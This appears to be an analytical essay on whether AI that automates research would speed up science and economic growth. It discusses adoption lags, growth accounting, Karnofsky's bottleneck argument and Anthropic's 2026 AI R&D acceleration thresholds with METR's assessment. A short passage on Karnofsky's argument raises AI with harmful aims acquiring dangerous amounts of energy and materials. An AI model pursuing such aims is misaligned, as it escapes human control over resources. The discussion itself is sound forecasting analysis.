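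Ramani and Wang report that readers most often reply that AI could automate AI research and become intelligent enough to overcome the other obstacles. They answer that automating AI research faces many of the same obstacles, and that intelligence alone wouldn't automate the rest of the economy. Their second point is stronger, because AI research depends more on computers than on lab experiments or planning permission, so an AI company might automate much of it while construction and hospitals stayed the same.

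Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Invention produces new methods, such as a better way to train a model, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and firms choose to use a product, and diffusion happens when organisations, laws and habits change around it.

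If an AI system invents a method for designing catalysts, the substances that speed up chemical reactions, a software company still has to turn it into a product that works with a chemical firm's own data. The firm's chemists have to try the product and come to trust it. Then the firm and its competitors have to change their plants, and regulators may have to change their standards.

Slow adoption could also hold back invention. In slides for a talk, Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn from practical use, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superhuman AI largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan's argument is more convincing for a household robot, which has to cope with thousands of unfamiliar kitchens, than for a system that improves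 AI software and can test each change on the company's own computers.

### Faster adoption

Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries was 4.3 years shorter for every decade later it was invented. The lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend is much older than digital technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

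A straight-line decline in lags cannot continue indefinitely. The internet, dated from 1983, had an average lag of six years in the newer study. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years a decade from there, they would reach zero around 1997 and then become negative, which is impossible. The table also shows large differences between technologies of similar age. Solar power took four times as long to spread as personal computers, although its lag is measured from a date only 19 years earlier.

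WIPO attributes much of this to infrastructure. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022 because people already had phones, computers and the internet. Electric cars, by contrast, needed charging stations. New genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because breeders have to adapt them to local soils and pests. An AI-designed crop would still need much the same field trials, while an AI-written program could be released overnight as an update.

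A technology can become available everywhere in days and still take years to do a large share of people's work. According to estimates in Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in those hours. The estimates predate the agents of 2026, so usage has probably grown, but they still illustrate the delay.

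Defenders of fast change can add that AI would do some of the work of adoption. It could rewrite old software, train employees in their own languages, design new factory layouts and draft safety documents. Comin and Hobijn's model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. In the model, firms adopt a technology once its value covers the up-front cost. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of that cost to the cost at which they would adopt immediately. If the ratio is eight and the lag is 30 years, halving the cost cuts the lag to 20 years, and halving it again cuts it to ten.

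How much AI could reduce the cost depends on what the money is spent on. AI might halve the cost more than once for a hospital that spends most of the money on reorganising records and training nurses. But if a steel company spends most of it on furnaces, free advice from AI would make little difference until AI also made furnaces cheaper to build.

### Discoveries that few people have to adopt

Some discoveries matter before they spread widely. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. The bomb changed world politics without households having to buy anything or industries having to reorganise around it. The Manhattan Project still needed more than 100,000 workers and enormous factories, and it moved fast because a government at war was willing to spend almost any amount to finish it quickly.

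Discoveries in software can be used almost immediately. If an AI system finds a way to train models with half the computing power, the company that owns it can use the method the same week. A previously unknown flaw in common software is dangerous as soon as one attacker knows about it. In both cases, the people who make the discovery can use it without persuading anyone else. The adoption-lag objection therefore does little to answer worries about cyberattacks or AI that speeds up its own development, though it has much more force against forecasts of cheap energy, better housing or higher incomes for most people.

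### A later start or a lower speed

The objection can mean that the benefits of automated science would arrive late, or that they would also arrive slowly once they began. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a constant lag postpones growth without lowering its rate. If the lag is *D* years, productivity this year reflects the best technology of *D* years ago and rises as fast as that technology was improving then.

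Suppose science produces ten important discoveries a year, each takes 20 years to reach wide use, and AI raises the number to 100 a year in 2030. People would notice no change until 2050, when the number of new technologies coming into use each year would rise from ten to 100. If a tenth of the discoveries took only two years, the number would nearly double in 2032, to ten quick discoveries and nine slow ones a year.

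A tenfold acceleration in discovery would never fully reach the public if society could absorb only so many changes at once. If science produced 100 discoveries a year instead of 10, but builders, teachers and managers could put only 20 into use, the backlog would grow by 80 each year. The historical studies can't show where such a limit lies, because they measure how long single technologies took to spread, and nobody has observed a society that had to absorb ten times the usual number of inventions.

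### What past lags can predict

The historical lags occurred when research labour was scarce, so a forecaster has to ask which parts of them depended on that scarcity. A million extra engineers might have worked out unit drive and single-storey factory layouts ten or twenty years earlier and made electricity cheaper. But they wouldn't have made the old buildings wear out sooner or ended immigration from Europe. Past lags are therefore poor evidence about delays caused by missing expertise, though they are much better evidence about delays caused by durable equipment and political choices.

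More researchers could also look for inventions that suit existing equipment. A chemist with a thousand promising catalysts, rather than just one, can choose a catalyst that works in a company's existing plant, which the company might otherwise have to rebuild. That could make adoption faster than it has been in the past.

The record so far only weakly supports the idea that more research shortens lags. American research effort has grown enormously since the 1930s, but adoption has sped up at almost the same rate as it did before 1950. Roads, schools and telephone lines spread over the same period, so their effects are hard to separate from those of research.

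Faster invention could delay some purchases. A machine that costs $600,000 and saves $200,000 a year pays for itself in three years. If a much better model appears every ten years, a factory owner has good reason to buy now. If one appears every year, an owner who buys now may never recover the $600,000, because competitors who wait for a better model will soon have lower costs and cut their prices.

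## Whether research is the right kind of work to track

A factory owner who puts off buying a new machine may still use AI straight away to answer customers and keep the accounts. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think that everyday work of this kind will produce most of AI's economic value, and that research will produce much less. They make the case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). (Epoch AI is an organisation that studies trends in AI, and R&D is research and development.) Their argument has two premises:

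1. Research accounts for a small part of economic growth, so automating it would add less than automating work in general.
2. AI that could do everything a researcher does could also do most other jobs.

If both are true, AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it automates science. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to put many people out of work well before technology or medicine starts to advance explosively. Automated science would then be a late milestone, because forecasters would already have seen from layoffs and productivity figures how capable AI had become.

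They grant that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that research would be AI's most valuable use. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Barnett added that this doesn't make technological progress unimportant, because progress depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour as well as research.

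### How they get to 20%

Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of that came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and buildings. Total factor productivity contributed about 0.8 percentage points. Erdil and Barnett attribute half of this, 0.4 points, to research, which makes research responsible for 21% of labour productivity growth. They take 0.2 points for privately funded research from official statistics and add another 0.2 for public research. They credit much of the remaining productivity growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

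The figure for public research comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who studied changes in federal research budgets that were mostly unexpected and had no obvious link to the state of the economy. They found that increases in civilian research funding raised business productivity 8 to 15 years later. They first estimated that government research accounted for about a quarter of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War, and a quarter of 0.8 is 0.2. In a December 2025 revision, they lowered the estimate to a fifth.

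According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the figure for private research covers only spillovers, the benefits that reach other firms. The total effect also includes the gains to the firms that paid for the research. A separate official series, FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, appears to measure those gains, and it implies about 0.12 points a year from 1987 to 2022. With this addition and the lower estimate for public research, the total is 0.48 points, or 25% of productivity growth, so the omission doesn't weaken the argument much.

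### Growth that depends on earlier research

Health is a larger gap in the accounts, because gross domestic product (GDP) includes what people pay for treatment but not the value of living longer. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) cites an estimate that about 30% of American research spending goes on medicine and health. American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018, and one study the paper cites valued the gains from longer life at more than the measured growth in consumption. Research doesn't deserve all the credit, since clean water and anti-smoking campaigns also saved many lives, though those relied on research too.

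Capital deepening may also depend on research. In the standard theory of growth, giving workers more of the same machines eventually adds little output, just as a typist gains little from a third computer, so firms keep investing only because technology improves. If research produced half of total factor productivity growth, one could also credit it with half of the investment that followed, which would raise its contribution to about 0.9 points, or 46% of productivity growth.

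AI could change this relationship. A computer that can do a typist's job is useful without a typist, so firms could keep adding machines after they ran out of workers to use them. Erdil and Barnett expect such an economy to reinvest its output in more capital. They think growth could reach ten times today's rate or more without most of the increase coming from formal research.

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, argues that workers learn quickly when a process is new but can learn only a limited amount from it. For millennia, European farmers used a harness that half-strangled their horses, and this experience did not lead them to a better one. Invaders from the east brought it in the sixth century. If learning stalls without new inventions, some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to experience also depends on earlier research.

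But Young's model supports them in another way. When invention is cheap, new technologies arrive faster than people gain experience in producing them, so the speed of learning determines the rate of growth. Subsidies for invention then have no effect on long-run growth. This might be true of a world with millions of AI researchers, unless AI also learned from production faster than people do.

### A small budget with high returns

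Research could account for little growth because it is ineffective or because countries do little of it. Jones and Summers offer a way to tell these apart. The United States spends about 2.7% of GDP on research, and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. Suppose one year's research causes one year's growth, and the gain lasts forever. If people value benefits 5% less for each year they wait, a permanent gain of 1.8% is worth 1.8%/0.05, or 36%, of a year's output. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of about $13 per dollar spent.

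That is too generous, because research doesn't cause all growth and its benefits take time to arrive. After several corrections, Jones and Summers settle on a conservative figure of about $5, or $10 or even $20 if they include better health or correct for errors in measuring inflation. Even if research adds only the 0.4 points that Erdil and Barnett credit it with, the same formula gives 0.4/0.05/2.7, or about $3 per dollar, before accounting for delays. So research can be an excellent investment even if it explains only a fifth of growth.

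Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI workers would do more good in general labour than in research. They estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which economists call an elasticity of output of 0.6. They think this is around five times the elasticity for research, which implies about 0.12 for research. They add that the economy spends 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

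Their conclusion follows if AI can multiply either kind of work at will. Doubling all labour would raise output by about 52% (2^0.6), while doubling research would eventually raise it by about 9% (2^0.12). But suppose AI workers are scarce at first and add only 5% to the labour force. Spread across the economy, they would raise output by about 3%. The same workers could double research labour, and if laboratories and equipment doubled too, output would eventually rise by 9%. Erdil and Barnett also give a higher elasticity of 0.3, rather than 0.12, which follows if research drives all growth in total factor productivity. The gain would then be 23%.

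The ratio of 20 to 1 therefore works against them while AI labour is scarce, because even a small addition to the total workforce would greatly expand research if it all went there. A company might still sell its AI for ordinary work, since most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. The returns to research could also fall as it expands. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that adapted Jones and Summers's method to estimate the return on additional research, remained "relatively skeptical" that faster innovation should be society's main priority.

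### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

To show that research needs more than reasoning, Erdil and Barnett took a list of medical scientists' tasks from O*NET, an American survey of occupations. They judged whether AI could do each task using only language, logic and mathematics, which they define to include writing reports, coding and proving theorems.

| Importance | Task | Reasoning alone? |
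|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments | No |
| 78 | Teach doctors, students and technicians | Yes |
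| 77 | Study health and bodily processes | No |
| 75 | Write scientific articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of disease | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and researchers | Yes |

Six of the 14 tasks got a "yes", including only one of the top five. Erdil and Barnett say they guessed at these labels, and several could go the other way. Planning a study is largely mental work, while standardising a manufacturing procedure may well require someone to visit the factory. They also used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only reasoning, complex use of a computer or physical presence. The results again suggested that much research is hands-on or requires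 long periods of independent work, but this mainly adds a model's guesses to their own.

The table is better evidence against full automation than against a large acceleration. In Benjamin Jones's model of a research budget, if AI took over six of 14 equally demanding human tasks and all research machines became infinitely productive, progress could be up to seven times as fast. Scientists would still do the other eight tasks. A forecaster who waited for AI to take over those as well would miss most of the change.

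It is also unclear whether ordinary jobs would be automated before research. Nurses and cooks need physical skill too, and they work in less orderly places than most laboratories. Some research, such as AI research, is attractive to automate early because the researchers earn high salaries, need few official permissions and, unlike surgeons, can throw away a failed attempt.

### Mathematics and software since 2025

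Erdil and Barnett rejected the idea that AI would "first automate science, then automate everything else". In pure mathematics, the evidence is against them. By autumn 2026 AI had settled open problems that leading mathematicians cared about, while the latest annual productivity figures showed no sign that it had taken over a large share of ordinary work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that American labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, compared with 3.0% in 2024 and a long-run average of about 1.9%.

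Erdil and Barnett's reasoning holds up better than the slogan. They counted proving theorems among the things AI could do by reasoning alone, so their test would predict the early success in mathematics. That success shows that a forecaster can learn something important from research before the broad disruption they expected to come first. It doesn't show that medical research will follow soon, because fields differ so much in what a result requires.

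Research on AI is a closer test, because it needs no wet laboratory but requires abilities they thought reasoning models lacked, such as operating a computer and completing long projects. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had many of these abilities, but reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. OpenAI's agents also couldn't complete most of their longer tasks alone. So the premise that full automation needs more than reasoning has held up, even in a field that suits AI well.

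According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett thought that after AI mastered reasoning, only one or two major hurdles might remain, such as acting independently, while Erdil expected each success to reveal new difficulties. The rejected papers fit Erdil's view a little better, since agents that could finish the engineering lacked judgement about research. Many office jobs need less of that judgement, so if it proves hard to automate, those jobs may be automated before AI research is, as Erdil and Barnett predicted.

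### When a small share of the economy matters most

People worried about the dangers of AI have a reason to track research whatever its share of growth. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, but automating their work could start the feedback loop that Karnofsky describes. Weapons design and hacking also employ few people but can have large consequences. A government might care more about a sudden advance in one of these than about a much larger gain in retail productivity.

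Erdil and Barnett thought a runaway acceleration in AI research was unlikely. Epoch had earlier estimated about even odds that software could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate if researchers' effort were the only input. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. That computing power and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the experiments matter.

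How far thinking could replace computing depends on Jones's θ for AI research. Erdil and Barnett use a related measure, the elasticity of substitution, and cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a θ of about −0.43. If AI research had the same θ, and thinking and computing counted equally, infinitely fast thinking would speed it up about fivefold (2^(1/0.43)) on a fixed stock of computers.

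They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and a figure from factories is a poor substitute. Even with this ceiling, a company could make as much progress in one year as would take five years at today's pace. That might barely show up in GDP at first, but regulators would have a fifth of the time to respond.

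## Whether the objections hit the milestone or only the forecast

A sudden advance in AI research would leave regulators short of time only if AI sped up the whole research process, and automating nearly all of the work may not achieve that. Holden Karnofsky regards this as the weakest point in his own argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what science and technology need to advance. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. The last 1% could then hold back the rest. He adds that even AI able to do everything people do might have to wait for experiments to finish.

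The same gap affects the expert surveys he cites, which ask when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. As Karnofsky points out, respondents may have pictured something slightly less capable, or machines that people don't instinctively trust with certain tasks. Their estimates would then be for when machines reach the 99%, rather than full automation.

How much the last 1% matters depends on how long it takes. If people's remaining tasks took up 1% of the time in a typical project and AI did everything else instantly, projects could go 100 times as fast under Amdahl's law, which is ten times the acceleration Amodei forecasts. But if the remaining tasks were 1% of the items on a list, they could still include three years of watching patients in a twelve-year project, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of four at most.

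### A short list of technologies

Karnofsky thinks the objection is about right. He admits that he hasn't shown how every necessary activity, including waiting for experiments, could become quick or automatic. But he replies that extreme automation of a few activities might be enough. AI might only have to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant. More computers could run more AI, which would improve all these technologies further.

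Many of the obstacles that slow medicine don't apply to the items on this list. A solar panel needs no clinical trial, and a mining company can use robots without persuading millions of households to buy them. But physical obstacles remain. A large chip factory takes years to build, a new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and a spacecraft needs months to reach even the nearest planets.

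Slow steps have a different effect when the product is more factories, because they lengthen the doubling time. Suppose that a set of robots, mines and solar panels can build a second set like itself in two years. After 20 years there would be about 1,000 sets, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year wouldn't have doubled. If each doubling took ten years, there would be only four sets after 20 years, or growth of about 7% a year. The list can therefore still hold despite physical bottlenecks if the doubling time is short, but Karnofsky doesn't estimate it. The list also has its own 99% problem, because if the supply of one essential mineral grew by only 3% a year, it would eventually limit everything else to about that rate unless engineers found a substitute.

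Karnofsky names two possible consequences of such growth. The first, that AI with harmful aims could gain access to dangerous amounts of energy and materials, requires nothing beyond the list. The second, digital people (computer simulations of human minds), would also require a great deal of neuroscience. He suggests that AI might do this research through virtual experiments or by learning much faster from real ones, but both methods depend on overcoming the experimental limits that the short list was supposed to avoid.

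### Early tests and late proof

A forecaster who uses a capability milestone still has to argue that faster science will follow. An outcome milestone avoids this, but reaching it depends on institutions as well as AI. Two countries with the same AI could reach "ten times as many new medicines a year" a decade apart because one had slower regulators.

An acceleration also takes time to notice. Suppose a company's models gain 12 points a year on some index, and any measurement may be wrong by three points. If the pace doubles, the models will be only two points ahead of the old trend after two months, which is within the error. After six months they will be six points ahead, which is more than the error, but by then they will have made a year's progress at the old pace.

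PASTA covers every human activity that faster science requires, so a human bottleneck can only mean that PASTA will arrive later than people expect, not that its effects will be disappointing. If machines can't do the paperwork that holds back new drugs, for example, PASTA has not arrived. But even after it arrives, experiments could still have to wait for natural processes, such as a mouse growing old.

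A definition this broad is hard to test. Suppose a company announces in 2032 that its machines can do all the necessary activities, but by 2035 science has not sped up. A defender of PASTA could reply that the machines lacked something, perhaps the ability to win a hospital's trust. That might be true, but if defenders can always make this reply, the only convincing sign of PASTA is that science has already sped up, and PASTA gives no more warning than an outcome milestone.

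### What each objection challenges

The table sorts the objections by their main target. "Value" here means how much the milestone tells people about the things they care about.

| Objection | Main target | What a forecaster could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge needs a community's criticism and acceptance | Definition | Specify who checks and who accepts the results |
| AI will automate fields and tasks at different times | Definition | Name the fields and tasks |
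| Results that nobody understands are incomplete progress | Value | Specify whether understanding counts |
| More papers need not mean more progress | Value | Count results that people have tested or used |
| Automating ordinary work matters more than automating research | Value | Name the consequence of interest |
| One slow step limits the whole of research | Size of the acceleration | Estimate how much of the time AI can't shorten |
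| Simulations and robots can't replace many experiments | Size of the acceleration | Measure how many experiments a result still needs |
| Reviewers and regulators can't keep up | Timing | Add the time for review and trials |
| Discoveries take decades to spread | Timing | Forecast use separately from discovery |

Only the two objections to the definition would prevent people from agreeing on when AI had reached the milestone, and more specific wording largely answers both. The other seven could all be correct even if AI had plainly reached the milestone.

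Some objections apply to different claims in different cases. A five-year drug trial delays only the benefits if no other project depends on its result, but it limits the speed of research if chemists need the result before they can design the next drug.

### Two thresholds at Anthropic

The forecast of acceleration is most likely to hold in AI research, because experiments there are mostly computation. If automation didn't speed up AI research, it would be hard to believe that it could speed up biology.

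Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's safety policy contains both kinds of milestone. The capability milestone is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The outcome milestone is a doubling in the pace at which AI improves. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

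The company's assessment changed quickly. In August it reported an acceleration of less than twofold. In September, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it put the figure at 1.5 or more in its report on the model Claude Opus 5.5, but did not claim a sustained doubling caused by AI. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The next day it told investors that it had met the outcome threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

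Anthropic judged that it had met the outcome milestone while still far from the capability milestone. A forecaster who waited for AI to replace every researcher would have missed a possible doubling of the pace. Full automation may therefore be a poor warning sign even if the forecast of acceleration is right.

The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so the company doesn't have to wait for proof. But this turns the milestone into a forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it to happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also revised the threshold earlier in the year.

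Outsiders have one independent check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluation organisation spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

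That interval includes values well below and well above two, so even evaluators with access to internal data couldn't be sure whether the pace had doubled. They had the same difficulty with earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by mid-July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimate also relies on unreleased models, and Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public ones could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed.

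AP reported that METR had its own doubts. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look larger. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check the estimate properly.

### More automation than acceleration

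Measures of how much AI does at Anthropic have risen much more than the pace of progress.

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Productivity, as estimated by staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI |
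| Rate at which benchmark scores improve | About 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 |

The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least collaborating closely on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic produced these figures itself and acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

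The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews that METR conducted. In May METR (2026) had itself criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions from a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. But a twelvefold gain in productivity isn't necessarily inconsistent with a doubled pace. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of the work that sets the pace and did nothing for the other half, research would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. (The comparison is rough, because the twelvefold figure describes the latest internal model and the benchmark estimate covers a whole year.)

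The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. METR nevertheless saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Both can be right if AI can take over much of the reviewing too.

Spending is an even less reliable guide to pace. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in early July to about $600 in late August. The increase shows that researchers were using more AI, or more expensive AI, but it doesn't show how much more they discovered.

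### When the feedback sustains itself

A doubled pace could be a step towards the runaway improvement that Karnofsky describes, or it could level off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines which is more likely. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI improving ever faster even if companies stop adding staff and computing power. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because each improvement may make the next harder to find, or a shortage of data or chips may weaken the feedback.

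Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- The first is the percentage improvement in algorithms that comes from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, since both have been roughly tripling every year.
- The second is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
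- The third is the number of points AI gains as algorithms become more efficient. Past data suggest about 6.5, which means that a 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The second quantity is the least certain, so they calculate how large it must be for the product of all three to exceed 1. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which makes the product about 0.6.

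At 0.6, one extra point leads to better research that adds another 0.6 of a point, which then adds 0.36, and so on, for a total of about two and a half points. Feedback of this strength can make progress much faster while a company keeps adding staff and chips, but the pace doesn't keep rising by itself. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore not enough to show that improvement has become self-sustaining. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point, and the gains would not shrink with each round.

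The 9% is a loose estimate from before METR's assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used to train a model, and AI finds a way to eliminate almost all of the computation in one of them. The total falls by almost half, but further work on that process can save very little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, its first harvest is a poor predictor of the next.

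A lasting acceleration might still be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output, and they show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broader ones. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate mostly test work that a computer can grade, so they are good evidence that automation can speed up fields with that kind of work but weak evidence of how much AI could speed up biology.

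### What a milestone would have to report

The statement "AI can do research" leaves out most of what readers need to judge what will follow. A more useful announcement would include the field, how far the work has progressed from idea to use, which steps people still do, and the observed change in pace. The table covers these four points for three cases from 2026.

| Field | Stage reached | Steps people still do | Observed change in pace |
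|---|---|---|---|
| AI research at Anthropic | Models with higher benchmark scores | Supervise the work and make the most important contributions to training | About 1.9 times on well-specified tasks |
| Pure mathematics at OpenAI | Claimed proofs, fewer than half with complete computer-checkable versions | Confirm that formal statements match the original problems | No agreed measure |
| Drug design at Novo Nordisk | Molecules that have not yet entered trials | Run clinical trials and decide on approval | About 5.3 times for design cycles, on the company's figures |

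The last column can't be interpreted on its own. Novo Nordisk's figure is the largest, but it describes one part of a process that takes more than ten years. Anthropic's is smaller but covers nearly everything between a research idea and a trained model. The reports should also state what baseline they compare the new pace with and how much of the change is due to AI. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the baseline and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI by itself would have raised it to only about 1.5 times the baseline.

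*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help fill in such a table for AI research. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. This share should rise as machines take over more of the work. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they spend most of the day checking what AI has done, checking may be the next bottleneck. According to a summary of the paper, no single measure tracks automation perfectly, but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses.

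Companies have reasons to keep some of these figures secret. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share the most sensitive measures only with governments or outside auditors. Forecasters would then have to rely on the auditors' summary, though regulators could act on the full figures.
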